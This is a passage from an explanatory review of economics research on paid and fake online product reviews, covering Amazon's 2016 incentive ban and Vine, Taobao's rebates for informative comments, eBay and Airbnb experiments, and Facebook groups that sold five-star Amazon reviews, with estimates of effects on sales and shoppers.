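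### Comparing reviews of the same product

Park, Shin and Xie collected their data in September 2016, just before the ban. Reviews that disclosed an incentive averaged 4.73 stars, and verified purchase reviews averaged 4.08. Among reviews of the same product, the difference was 0.48 stars after adjusting for when each review appeared and for the reviewer's rank and number of reviews. Some of the verified purchasers had probably received hidden incentives, so the true difference may be larger.

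People who accept free products may simply rate more generously than other reviewers. Among Amazon's top 1,000 reviewers, 620 had written reviews both with and without a disclosed incentive, and they gave 0.17 stars more when they disclosed one. This is much less than the 0.48-star gap, so differences between reviewers may explain a good part of that gap. But the two estimates cover different products, and top reviewers have a reputation to protect, so subtracting one from the other would not cleanly measure how much the choice of reviewers matters.

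Park, Shin and Xie used scores from Consumer Reports, an American organization that tests products, to see whether the effect depended on quality. For 105 appliances and electronic products, the difference between disclosed and verified reviews was about 0.49 stars for the lowest-scoring products in a category and about 0.12 for the highest-scoring. The sample is small, so these figures are rough, but the pattern is plausible because 96% of disclosed reviews in the main dataset gave four or five stars, which left little room for a good product to score much better than a bad one. The disclosed reviews therefore raised ratings and made them less informative about quality.

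### What payment does to tone

In an experiment, researchers can decide at random who gets paid, which removes the seller's choice of reviewers. Woolley and Sharif (2021) did this in a series of studies, reported in *Incentives Increase Relative Positivity of Review Content and Enjoyment of Review Writing*. In one study, described in *Let's Talk About Incentivizing Reviews*, they asked 800 users of Netflix, Hulu and Amazon Prime Video to review the services. Some received 20 cents, some a chance to win $200, some a chance to win AirPods worth the same amount, and the rest nothing.

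Across Woolley and Sharif's experiments, incentivized reviews expressed more positive emotion relative to negative emotion, as measured by two language-processing programs and human judges (Cornell Chronicle, *Incentivized product reviews*). *What Happens When Companies Pay* (2021) reports that payments as small as $0.20 or $1.00 made reviews 40% to 70% more positive. Payment also made writing more enjoyable, which may explain why the reviews were more positive. The effect was weaker when the reward was not directly tied to writing the review (Florida News Times, *Incentive product reviews*).

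These participants had no seller to please and little reason to feel indebted, so payment seems to change the tone of reviews even without most of the pressures in a review club. But the percentages describe the wording of reviews and can't be converted into star ratings.

Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, found the opposite effect in a randomized experiment by Airbnb, the home rental platform. Airbnb offered some guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The coupons brought in more reviews, which tended to be more negative than those in the control group. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* found that incentives on Glassdoor, where people review their employers, made ratings less extreme by bringing in people with moderate opinions.

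The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In the streaming experiment, people in every group wrote reviews, so payment could change only what they wrote. Airbnb's coupon also changed who wrote, because some guests would not have left a review without it. Free products on Amazon could change both, but sellers had no reason to recruit a representative sample of their customers.

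Reviews can become more positive even when a platform pays for them instead of a seller. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* used Amazon as a comparison for a site that suddenly began paying for reviews, and found that the site's reviews became significantly more positive. More critical reviews don't always help buyers. Airbnb's extra reviews led to more bookings for a while, but for fewer nights on average, and Fradkin and Holtz detected no change in revenue. Measures of how well the bookings went fell slightly.

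### The 2016 ban and Vine

On October 3, 2016, Amazon banned incentivized reviews unless they came through Vine, its own program. Books were exempt, so publishers could still send out advance copies. Amazon extended the ban to its British site on November 22.

Under Vine's rules at the time, Amazon invited reviewers it considered trustworthy and helpful. The supplier provided free products but did not choose who received them. Amazon did not require a review or reward high ratings, and it limited how many Vine reviews it displayed for each product. Reviewers still received a gift, but they had much less reason to please any particular supplier.

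In October 2016, only companies that supplied Amazon's own retail business could use Vine, as Klugerman (2016) explains in *Top 5 Questions About Amazon's Ban on Incentivized Reviews*. Independent sellers lost review clubs and could not use Vine, the permitted alternative. Amazon later opened Vine to independent sellers with registered brands. Until 2021, it also ran an Early Reviewer Program, which offered small gift cards to some buyers of products with few reviews, whatever rating they gave.

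Vine seems to have avoided much of the rating inflation. For 432 products with Consumer Reports scores, Park, Shin and Xie found no significant difference between Vine and verified purchase ratings, and no sign that Vine reviewers rated bad products more generously. Free products from sellers had been associated with a large difference in ratings for the same kinds of goods, so the seller's role was probably a bigger problem than the free product itself.

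This comparison adjusts for how much each reviewer had written and how highly Amazon ranked them. Vine reviewers tend to be more experienced than typical buyers, so their reviews could still change a product's average even if they rate like other buyers with similar records. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage?*, by contrast, describes Vine ratings as likely biased, but it found that the text of Vine reviews was more coherent and contained more relevant detail.

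The club reviews that Amazon banned had some useful detail. Jamshidi and colleagues found that the median disclosed review was 599 characters long, compared with 179 for ordinary reviews, and that 13% of disclosed reviews included a picture, compared with 1.3% of ordinary ones.

### Sales and ordinary reviews after the ban

Amazon deleted the old disclosed reviews gradually, and about 35% were still online in March 2017. Park, Shin and Xie used this delay to compare products that had lost some of these reviews with products that had lost none, using a difference-in-differences analysis. They measured sales by Amazon sales rank, where a lower number means more recent sales. The rank number rose 9.1% more for products that had lost reviews, so the disclosed reviews had apparently been helping them sell.

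The number of one-star verified reviews fell by about 4%, and a decline remained after adjusting for sales. Park, Shin and Xie conclude that disclosed reviews had misled some buyers into purchases that disappointed them. They found the same pattern when they compared identical products on Amazon's American and British sites during the seven weeks when only the American site had a ban.

This is good evidence that buyers did not ignore disclosed reviews, but it is less clear how much of the lost sales came from inflated ratings. Rank numbers rose by about 12% for products whose average had fallen the most, but also by 8% for those whose average had fallen less. Some of the effect probably came from the smaller number of reviews, which can make a product look less popular.

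The ban might also have changed what ordinary customers wrote. *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?* compared products whose reviews were at least 10% incentivized with products that had no incentivized reviews. The 2022 version used a synthetic control, a combination of unaffected products that closely tracked the affected ones before the ban. Later versions used difference-in-differences with matched products, and some findings reversed.

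| Version | Number of ordinary reviews | Length | Images | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first eight weeks after the ban | up 20% | down 28% | down 72% | 4% less positive |
| February 2024 | up | up | up | more positive |
| Latest version, retitled *Platform Intervention and Ecosystem Response* | up 5% | up 9% | up | unchanged |

The latest version deserves more weight because it draws on 15.3 million reviews, while the 2022 estimates rest on only 319 affected products. All three versions found that ordinary reviews increased in number and became more helpful, although in the 2022 version the increase in number was no longer statistically significant over 16 or 24 weeks. The latest version found no change in star ratings. It suggests that customers had been less inclined to add their own opinions when incentivized reviews already provided information. If deleted reviews are missing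 from the data, some affected products may be in the comparison group, which would tend to make the estimates too small.

### Whether payment went underground

Jamshidi and colleagues found that the number of new disclosed reviews fell sharply within a couple of months of the ban, but they could not tell what happened to undisclosed ones. Some sellers were probably hiding incentives already. The researchers trained a classifier on disclosed reviews and applied it to 98,594 reviews from 2016 that had neither the usual disclosure nor the marks of a clearly ordinary review. It flagged 21% of them, though many of these may have been false alarms. Only 296 were written by known incentivized reviewers about products known to have incentivized reviews.

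The ban gave sellers a stronger reason to hide payment. Before it, according to the software company Salsify, sellers could get hundreds or even thousands of reviews at minimal cost. For *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), researchers infiltrated a service that still arranged free products for Amazon reviewers. The service's members spread their reviews over time and wrote some negative ones to avoid detection. The researchers found Amazon's countermeasures ineffective.

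Some sellers went further and offered rewards only for positive reviews. In a 2023 survey reported in Which?'s *One in 10 Amazon customers offered 'bribes' for positive reviews*, 10% of British people who had bought from Amazon in the previous year had found a note or card in the packaging offering an incentive for a five-star review.

Neither source has a comparable figure from before the ban, so they show that hidden payment continued after the ban but not that the ban increased it. Park, Wu and colleagues examined sellers' strategies after the ban and concluded that a shift to undisclosed incentives did not drive the increase in ordinary reviews. Some sellers may still have switched to undisclosed incentives.

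## Taobao's rebates for informative reviews

On Amazon, sellers who gave away products could often choose the reviewers. Taobao, a huge Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba, began letting sellers pay for reviews in March 2012, but it used its own software to decide which reviews earned the money. Such payments might help buyers, because a seller who expects bad reviews has little reason to pay for more of them.

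### Why good sellers may pay more

The argument comes from the economics of advertising. Nelson argued in the 1970s that sellers of high-quality goods have more reason to advertise, and Milgrom and Roberts developed a formal model of the idea in 1986. A good seller can recover the cost of advertising from repeat customers, which a bad seller doesn't get. Buyers can therefore treat heavy advertising as what economists call a signal of quality, even if they learn nothing about the product from the advertisements.

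Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2016), in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality*, apply the argument to reviews. A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose a favorable review earns a seller v in future profit, an unfavorable one costs w, and the seller pays c for each review whatever it says. If a share g of the paid reviews are favorable, paying makes sense only if:

g > (w + c) / (v + w)

With v = 2 yuan, w = 10 yuan and c = 1 yuan, the seller gains only if more than 92% of the paid reviews are favorable. Buyers who see the offer can infer that the seller expects at least that share. If the reviews were free, the seller would still need more than 83% to be favorable, so in this example the risk of bad reviews deters bad sellers more than the payment does.

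That risk disappears if the seller pays only for praise, since any seller then gains as long as v is greater than c. The risk shrinks if the payment makes buyers' reviews kinder, or if w is small because bad sellers can reopen under new names. With w = 0, the seller in the example needs only 50% favorable reviews.

Rebates can also fail to signal quality if buyers strongly favor any seller who offers one, because bad sellers then have a reason to copy the offer. Li modeled rebates in online auctions in *Reputation, Trust, and Rebates* (2010) and found an equilibrium in which good and bad sellers both offer them. In that case, buyers learn nothing from the offer itself, though they can still learn from the reviews.

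A similar argument can apply even to fake praise, which can help buyers if the best firms fake the most, as Dellarocas showed in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (2006). Better firms may manipulate more when profit rises convexly with the rating, meaning that each improvement is worth more than the last. Suppose a seller of quality x pays k·e²/2 to raise its rating by e, and earns a·(x + e)²/2 from the result. If k is greater than a, the most profitable choice is:

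e = a·x / (k − a)

With a = 1 and k = 3, sellers of quality 2 and 4 get ratings of 3 and 6. The gap between them grows from 2 to 3, so buyers can tell them apart more easily if the random error in ratings stays the same.

But real star ratings stop at five, so a seller with 4.9 stars has almost nothing to gain. If profit levels off as the rating rises, worse sellers manipulate more. The cost k must also be similar for all sellers. Otherwise ratings partly reflect which sellers have the lowest k, as seems to have happened among hotels with small and large owners. Researchers later tested Dellarocas's prediction on Amazon sellers who bought five-star reviews through Facebook groups.

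### How the scheme worked

Taobao buyers could rate a purchase positive, neutral or negative, with or without a comment. If a buyer left no rating, Taobao usually posted a positive one automatically. Sellers knew buyers' phone numbers, and some called buyers repeatedly to ask them to change negative ratings. On average, 99% of a seller's ratings were positive, so shoppers had to rely on the comments to tell sellers apart.

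A seller who joined the rebate scheme chose a product, set a reward in cash or store coupons, and deposited the money with Taobao. Shoppers could see the offer on the product page before they bought. Taobao's software judged each comment by its length and content, including whether it mentioned the product's key features. Taobao paid for comments rated informative, whether or not they were favorable. A column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal pointed out that sellers could not choose which customers to reward. The average cash rebate was 1.41 yuan, or about 20 cents.

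Li had suggested such a scheme to Alibaba's research arm in late 2011, and Alibaba later provided the data for the study. These ties are a reason to look closely at the study's methods, though they don't mean its results are wrong.

### Which sellers offered rebates

Li and colleagues examined about seven million transactions by 12,857 randomly selected sellers between September 2012 and February 2013. They focused on cellphones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans. About 61% of the sellers offered a rebate on at least one product in that period, but only 18% of the monthly observations of individual products included a rebate.

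Sellers with better ratings were more likely to offer rebates. For the same seller and product, a one-point rise in the seller's percentage of positive ratings for the month was associated with 4% higher odds of a rebate. The association was also positive when comparing different sellers, and using the previous month's ratings made little difference. These results support the signaling argument, although the percentage is a crude measure of quality because it is nearly always close to 99.

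The evidence is less clear on whether rebates mainly helped newcomers. Taobao gave sellers a grade that rose as they collected positive ratings. When a seller's grade rose one level, its odds of offering a rebate on a given product fell by 16%, which is consistent with sellers needing signals less once they have a reputation. But sellers with higher grades were more likely to offer rebates than sellers with lower grades. Li and colleagues suggest this is because experienced sellers were more familiar with Taobao's tools.

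### Sales and ratings on Taobao

Li and colleagues estimated the effect on sales by comparing the same product from the same seller in months with and without a rebate, so lasting differences between sellers or between products don't affect the estimate. They also adjusted for the month, the price, and earlier sales and ratings. Sales were about 29% higher with a rebate.

Buyers were probably not just responding to a discount. Cash rebates alone were associated with 21% higher sales, but the average cash rebate was less than 1% of the average product price of 173 yuan. Even on the study's higher estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price, a discount that small would have raised sales by only about 3%. Coupons were associated with a 31% increase, but the researchers did not know the coupons' value, so it is harder to rule out that buyers were responding to the discount.

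Ratings without a comment also increased by 14%, although they could not earn a rebate. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the offer attracted buyers who did not want the money. But some of those buyers may have intended to write a comment and not bothered. Sellers also chose when to offer rebates, and some may have improved their photos or promoted the product in the same month. Li and colleagues doubt that such changes explain much, but their method cannot rule them out.

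The effect should be largest where buyers are most unsure of quality or have the most to lose. It was about 40% for cellphones and 39% for jeans, but small and not statistically significant for memory cards. Masks fit this prediction less well, because buyers have to use a mask to judge it, yet the effect was only 13% in the main analysis. It was 28% when the researchers analyzed masks separately.

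Rebates also produced more detailed reviews. The share of transactions with a comment of at least 24 Chinese characters rose by about 7 percentage points, from an overall average of 21%. The share of positive ratings fell by less than 0.2 points, so Li and colleagues conclude that rebates did not bias feedback. But nearly all ratings were already positive, which left little room for an upward bias to appear. The study shows that rebates attracted buyers, but it did not measure their satisfaction separately, so it does not show that they made better choices.

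### Rebates without a guarantee on eBay

Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, sold identical USB drives on eBay through two accounts with similar records. They offered buyers either no rebate or a rebate of $1 or $2 for honest feedback, and shipped the drives either immediately or after two weeks. The slow shipping gave buyers a reason to complain. The drives sold for less than $4 on average, so these rebates were far larger relative to the price than Taobao's.

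| Rebate | Fast shipping: buyers who left feedback | Slow shipping: buyers who left feedback | Slow shipping: positive | Slow shipping: neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 46 | 12 of 20 | 7 | 5 |
| $1 | 23 of 29 | 12 of 16 | 9 | 3 |
| $2 | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 10 | 1 |

All the feedback after fast shipping was positive. After slow shipping, complaints became rarer as the rebate grew, even though buyers who complained could still collect it. Cabral and Li conclude that the feedback sellers buy is biased.

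The numbers are very small. If rebates had no effect, complaints would still fall by at least as much as they did between no rebate and $2 about one time in ten by chance. However, a regression that pooled 201 sales found that the $2 rebate made feedback significantly more positive.

Gratitude is one possible explanation. In the first phase of the experiment, an assistant mistakenly paid the $1 rebates before buyers had left feedback. Feedback was just as common in that phase as in the next, when buyers had to leave it first. In the published 2015 version, Cabral and Li report that larger rebates barely increased feedback, and they interpret buyers' behavior as reciprocity.

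On eBay, rebates did not raise the number of bidders or the price. A buyer who planned to leave feedback should have bid more for a USB drive that came with a $2 refund, so many bidders probably overlooked the offer or didn't believe it. Taobao held the rebate money and guaranteed payment. Li and colleagues point out that eBay buyers had no such guarantee and may have feared losing the rebate if they complained. The product may also matter, since Taobao's rebates had little effect on sales of memory cards, which are much like USB drives.

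### Airbnb's coupons and the quality of matches

Airbnb's coupons came from the platform instead of the seller. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analyzed about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. If a guest had not posted a review eight or nine days after checkout, Airbnb sent a reminder, and for a random half of the listings the reminder offered a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate for these stays from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars.

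Later guests at listings in the coupon group gave slightly lower ratings and spent between 1% and 2% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, even though the extra reviews should have helped them choose. Complaints did not change measurably, but only about 1% of stays led to one.

Some of the new reviews may have been too generous. Listings with a five-star review in the coupon group later received ratings only about 0.02 stars lower than those with a five-star review in the control group. The coupon therefore made a five-star review a weaker sign of quality, even though it lowered the average rating. Fradkin and Holtz urge caution because this comparison, unlike the main ones, was not fully randomized.

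The experiment does not test whether reviews help buyers in general, because most listings in the control group eventually got a review anyway, and the median first review arrived only six days later than in the coupon group. Airbnb also showed star ratings only after three reviews and rounded them to the nearest half star, so one extra rating made little difference.

The coupon experiment also doesn't test signaling. Hosts did not choose to offer the coupons, so future guests could not have inferred anything about a host from them, even if they had known about them. In the 2021 version of their paper, Fradkin and Holtz suggest that a platform could pay only for informative text, as Taobao did.

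### What payment must reward

Whether paid reviews inform buyers depends first on who decides which reviews earn money. A seller who decides will usually want praise. Taobao left the decision to software that did not reward praise over criticism, so a bad seller who offered a rebate risked paying for detailed complaints. The software could check whether a comment mentioned a phone's battery, but probably not whether the comment was true.

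A seller's promise to reward criticism and praise equally is not enough to keep feedback honest. The eBay offer asked for honest feedback, yet complaints still seem to have become rarer. Buyers have more reason to trust the promise if the platform holds the money, but they may still feel grateful to the seller who provided it. Sellers can also bypass a neutral scheme, as some on Taobao do by putting notes in their packages that offer money only for positive feedback.

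A payment works as a signal only if shoppers also see the offer before they buy, and if making the offer is riskier for bad sellers than for good ones. Amazon's review clubs did not meet the second condition, because even a seller of poor products could expect mostly good reviews by favoring generous reviewers.

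## Five-star Amazon reviews bought through Facebook groups

Some Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and paid only for five-star reviews, whereas sellers on Taobao paid for informative comments, favorable or not. Studies of Yelp and TripAdvisor had to infer fraud from filtered reviews or from differences between sites, but in the Facebook groups researchers could see which products sellers were buying reviews for, and when. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into the groups and then tracked the products on Amazon. The study is also the first chapter of Sherry He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023).

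### How sellers buy a review

A seller posts a picture of the product in a Facebook group and offers a full refund in return for a five-star review. A member who accepts buys the product on Amazon at the normal price and posts the review. The seller then repays the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered an extra payment, averaging $6.24. The reviews count as fake because the refund depends on the five stars, and many reviewers never opened the package.

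Amazon labels these reviews as verified purchases because the reviewers did buy the products. But sellers routinely cover the cost, so the label doesn't prove that a review is honest. The hotel study used reviews from confirmed customers as a benchmark, and He and colleagues point out that this method would not work here.

Between late March and October 2020, researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day. Multiplying these figures would overstate the size of the market, because many sellers and reviewers probably belonged to several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

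### Which products bought reviews

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants working for Sherry He and colleagues picked posts in Facebook groups as randomly as they could and found the products on Amazon, which gave them a sample of about 1,500 products. The researchers compared these with other products that appeared in the same search results.

| When first seen recruiting | Products buying reviews | Competing products |
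|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Share rated below four stars | 14% | 19.5% |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median age | 5 months | 15 months |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

Most sellers who bought reviews did not have terrible ratings, and only about 8% of the products had no reviews. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on Amazon. The businesses that Yelp caught in its stings had much weaker reputations.

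However, the average of 4.4 may partly reflect earlier bought reviews rather than quality. Research assistants recorded the earliest post they could find, but a seller could have bought reviews before that, in another group or under another name.

The products ranged from humidifiers to teeth whiteners, and almost none came from a well-known brand, which fits Luca's result on restaurant chains. Sherry He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products had sellers in mainland China.

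### How many sales pay for one review

A seller who buys a review has to recover its cost through extra sales to ordinary customers. He and colleagues work out how many. Let P be the price and λ the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. The seller repays the reviewer P plus 6.56% for sales tax and 2.9% for PayPal's fee. Amazon passes on P minus its commission, a share c of the price. The seller also gives up a product that cost P(1 − λ) to make. With no extra payment to the reviewer, the total is:

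cost of one review = P(1 − λ + 0.0656 + 0.029 + c)

Each ordinary sale earns the seller P(λ − c). Amazon's commission is 8% in some categories and 15% in most others. At 8%, dividing the cost by the profit per sale gives:

break-even sales = (1.175 − λ) / (λ − 0.08)

The number of extra sales a seller needs to pay for a review depends only on the product's margin, because the price cancels out. In an example from He and colleagues, two products both sell for $25. One costs $15 to make, a margin of 40%, and its seller needs 2.4 extra sales. The other costs $20 to make, a margin of 20%, and its seller needs 8.1.

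The difference comes mostly from the profit on each sale. A review costs the two sellers fairly similar amounts, about $19.40 for the first and $24.40 for the second, but the first earns $8 on every ordinary sale and the second only $3. At a 15% commission, they would need about 3.4 and 21 extra sales to break even. Paying the reviewer an additional $6.24 would add about two sales to the second seller's break-even number at the lower commission, and less than one to the first seller's.

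Buying reviews is therefore a better deal for a seller who can charge the same price for a product that costs less to make. He and colleagues assume that the $15 product costs less because its quality is lower, which is probably common among lookalike goods from unfamiliar brands. But a high margin can also come from an efficient factory or a clever design. The formula also leaves out the risk of punishment and the number of sales each review brings in. A good product might gain more from each review if its new customers went on to praise it.

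The costs also help explain why sellers in these groups bought positive reviews of their own products rather than negative reviews of competitors' products. A seller who pays for a one-star review of a competitor's $25 product spends about $27 and gets none of it back from Amazon. The customers the competitor loses may go to any of dozens of similar products. Posting a fake negative review of the hotel next door on TripAdvisor was much cheaper and more likely to bring in that hotel's guests.

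Sellers of the typical product in the sample could afford to raise its rating noticeably. Raising a plain average from 4.4 to 4.6 takes 23 five-star reviews if the product already has 45 reviews. At $19.40 each, they cost about $450, which the seller would recover with 56 extra sales. Amazon doesn't use a plain average, so this estimate is rough.

### Ratings and sales during a campaign

Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, although a few long ones raised the mean to 23 days. Sellers tended to start them after several weeks of falling sales. New reviews then arrived nearly twice as fast, and the average score of each week's reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5.

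He and colleagues also estimated the changes using regressions that adjusted for lasting differences between products and for the calendar week. The percentages below are approximate because they are converted from their logarithmic estimates.

| Outcome | First two weeks of recruiting, compared with before | Following weeks, compared with before | Later weeks after the last post, compared with the month before it |
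|---|---|---|---|
| Average of new ratings | up 0.11 stars | no clear change | down 0.16 stars |
| New reviews per week | up 56% | up 38% | down 21% |
| Sales rank (lower means more sales) | down 23% | down 22% | up 9% |
| Search position (lower means nearer the top) | down 34% | down 35% | down 13% |

New ratings improved only briefly, and sales fell once sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. But products moved up Amazon's search results during a campaign and stayed there for at least two months after it ended, even as their sales and ratings declined.

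Products that had been on Amazon for four months or less and had at most eight reviews gained the most sales. Their sales rank fell by about 40% in the first two weeks, compared with 21% for other products. Their average rating did not rise, largely because 83% of them started with five stars. For these products, the number of reviews may have mattered more than the score.

The rise in sales includes the paid reviewers' own purchases. Sales were around 16 units a week before a campaign and roughly 20 during it, according to He and colleagues. If those figures are weekly, paid reviewers could account for all or nearly all of the four extra sales, because the products were also getting about five more reviews a week. But the researchers checked the remaining stock every two days and calculated sales per day, so the 16 and 20 may be daily figures. Daily figures would also make the ordinary review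 rate more plausible, since few products get six reviews for every 16 sales.

### What Amazon deleted

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers were seen buying them, compared with 23% for other products. The deleted reviews had a higher average score and nearly twice as many photos, although photos normally make a review look more trustworthy. He and colleagues take this as a sign that Amazon was fairly good at recognizing paid reviews.

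The 23% is harder to interpret. Some of the competing products may have been buying reviews without the researchers noticing, and Amazon may have deleted some honest reviews. The researchers also didn't start collecting the competitors' reviews until August 2020, so the two percentages cover different periods.

Even accurate deletion did little to stop the practice, because it came so late. Reviews that Amazon deleted had been online for more than 100 days on average, and half had lasted at least 53 days. Most campaigns were over within a month, so the seller had usually made the extra sales before the reviews disappeared. He and colleagues did not see Amazon remove the products, ban the sellers or lower the products in its search results. They suggest that lowering the products in search results could make buying reviews unprofitable, since sellers currently keep their higher position even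 after Amazon has found the fakes.

### The March 2020 purge

Sellers often cut their prices and bought more advertising when they started a campaign, so the pattern above does not show how much the reviews contributed. Sellers may also have timed their campaigns to changes in demand that researchers could not see.

Amazon helped with this problem in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual, and without the usual delay. Sellers who happened to start recruiting reviewers just before or during the purge paid for reviews that soon vanished. He and colleagues used 78 of these sellers' products as a control group and compared them with 1,412 products whose sellers had started at other times. To make the groups more alike, they matched products on age, ratings and number of reviews, which left 48 in the control group and 987 in the other.

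The comparison is valid only if Amazon did not target particular kinds of products, and it seems to have targeted reviewers instead. Among reviewers with several reviews in the data who lost at least one, 77% lost all of them, whereas most affected products lost less than a fifth of their reviews. After the researchers matched the two groups of products, prices and advertising also changed in similar ways in both.

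The difference-in-differences estimate for the logarithm of sales rank is −0.375. Since e to the power of −0.375 is about 0.69, bought reviews lowered the rank number by about 31% relative to the control group, as the dissertation correctly reports. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's August 2021 draft of *The Market for Fake Reviews* converts the logarithm incorrectly and gives the reduction as 45.5%, which is how much higher the rank number would be without the reviews.

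About half of this effect seems to come from the reviews preventing a further decline in sales. The rank number rose by about 22% for the control products, whose sales kept falling, and fell by about 16% for the products with bought reviews. The 31% fall in rank number doesn't mean that sales rose by 31%, because rank shows only a product's position relative to others.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few control products. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 45%. The result does not depend much on the dates that define the control group, since changing them gives reductions between 28% and 31%.

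The timing is a bigger worry because the purge came as the pandemic was changing what Americans bought, and adjusting for the calendar week removes only changes that affected all products equally. If the 48 control products included more goods that people stopped buying that month, the estimate would be too large. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis with pretend purges four weeks earlier and four weeks later, they found no effect at either date, which makes a general pandemic effect less likely. Something unusual could still have happened in the weeks around the real purge.

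### Whether good sellers were only advertising

If Dellarocas was right that the best firms can have the most to gain from manipulation, bought reviews might work like advertising and help buyers find good products. New products might especially need a few reviews to get started. In that case, customers drawn in by the bought reviews should have been satisfied, and the ratings should have stayed high after the seller stopped paying.

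After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers through Facebook groups, the share of new reviews with one star rose by about 70%. The increase was sharpest for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, and two months later more than 20% of their new reviews had one star. These newer products, the most likely to need help getting started, seem to have been especially bad.

He and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell whether a product's one-star reviews were written before or after its campaign. Depending on the settings, it was right 61% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The later reviews were more likely to include words such as "broke", "return" and "waste money", while the earlier ones had more words about particular products, such as "earplug" and "duvet". This fits the idea that later customers had expected better quality, though at 61% accuracy, many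 of the reviews were hard to tell apart.

The 70% rise is probably not a good measure of how many more customers felt cheated, because fake five-star reviews dilute the complaints during a campaign. Suppose 14% of genuine reviews have one star and 40% of the reviews posted during the campaign are fake. One-star reviews then make up 8.4% of the total. When the fakes stop, the share returns to 14%, a rise of 67%, even though genuine customers are as unhappy as before.

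The products' overall average ended up lower than before the campaign, which is more telling because dilution during the campaign cannot explain it, although earlier hidden campaigns might have inflated the starting level. There are other innocent explanations. Products may get worse ratings as they age, and any surge in sales may attract customers whom the product doesn't suit. Some customers may also have given one star to pull down a rating they thought was too high, not because the product was terrible. He and colleagues argue that these customers were still harmed, since they had probably paid too much or passed up something better.

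The evidence fits much better with bad sellers hiding low quality than with good sellers advertising. It doesn't show that every seller in the groups was bad, or that good sellers never buy reviews elsewhere.

Later work supports this reading by estimating quality more directly. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li's December 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust* defines quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer gives five stars. After removing the reviews they judged to be fake, they estimated average quality at 0.41 for products that bought reviews and 0.64 for products that didn't. If 40% of its reviews are fake, a product with a quality of 0.41 gets 65% positive reviews, about the same as the average product that didn't buy any.

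This estimate depends on identifying the fake reviews correctly. The researchers treated people as fake reviewers if they had given five stars to more than one product whose seller was known to have bought reviews. Some of those people may have liked the products, and removing their genuine reviews would make the products look worse than they were.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews can also affect shoppers who never buy the promoted products. If shoppers know that some sellers cheat but can't tell which, they will trust every high rating less. In the latest version of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) call this effect "mistrust" and the direct effect of a false rating "misinformation".

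In their basic model, an honest product's rating R equals its true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. A shopper who sees R expects a quality of:

expected quality = f·b + (1 − f)·R

Here f is the probability the shopper assigns to the seller having bought reviews, and b is the quality the shopper would expect if the seller had. If a product has a rating of 0.8, f is 30% and b is 0.5, the shopper expects a quality of 0.71. An honest seller whose product deserves 0.8 loses some customers because other sellers have bought reviews, and may have to cut the price to win them back.

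Gandhi and colleagues showed people Amazon product pages and asked them to estimate the chance that each product had bought reviews, paying more for better estimates. The December 2024 draft reports that people had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at identifying the products that used them. They were especially suspicious of five-star ratings, which are a bad indicator, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is a better indicator. Reading the reviews did not make them more accurate.

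The researchers then combined these beliefs with data on prices and sales to simulate the market with and without fake reviews. In the 2025 version, products with fake reviews sold 27.2% more units on average and their prices rose, as UCLA Anderson Review reports. Products without them sold 4.4% fewer units, and their prices fell. The price changes were small in the 2024 draft, where the median change was an increase of $0.23 for products with fake reviews and a cut of $0.06 for those without.

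Shoppers who buy honest sellers' products benefit from lower prices, but the simulations indicate that shoppers lose overall. Most of the loss comes from misinformation, which leads people to buy worse products. Mistrust also causes mistakes, such as passing up a good product, but stronger price competition largely makes up for them. In the 2024 draft, the estimated net loss was about $0.24, or 1% of the median purchase price.

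These results depend on how well the model describes shoppers and sellers. The model also leaves out some long-term effects, such as good sellers staying out of a market where they can't prove their quality.

### An experiment with 10,000 shoppers

An experiment can measure the harm from misleading reviews without a model of the whole market. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. One product was better than the rest, one was worse and three were average. The researchers designed the task to give people a real incentive to choose what they wanted.

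In an experiment by Akesson and colleagues, five groups saw different kinds of positive fake reviews for the worst product, and a control group saw none. The fake reviews made people more likely to choose a lower-quality product, with an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

That is far more than the 1% in the 2024 draft, but the two figures measure different things. In the experiment, one of only five products had fake reviews, and it was always the worst. Sellers also couldn't change their prices, so shoppers couldn't benefit from lower prices on products without fake reviews. The 12 cents is a better estimate of what a shopper can lose when they come across a well-promoted bad product than of the average cost of fake reviews across Amazon.

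Fake reviews had a smaller effect on people who distrusted customer reviews and a larger one on people who often shopped online. Robert Metcalfe, one of the researchers, told Axios in *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) that economists usually expect experienced buyers to be harder to fool. He said this result was because frequent Amazon users shop faster and tend to trust the site more.

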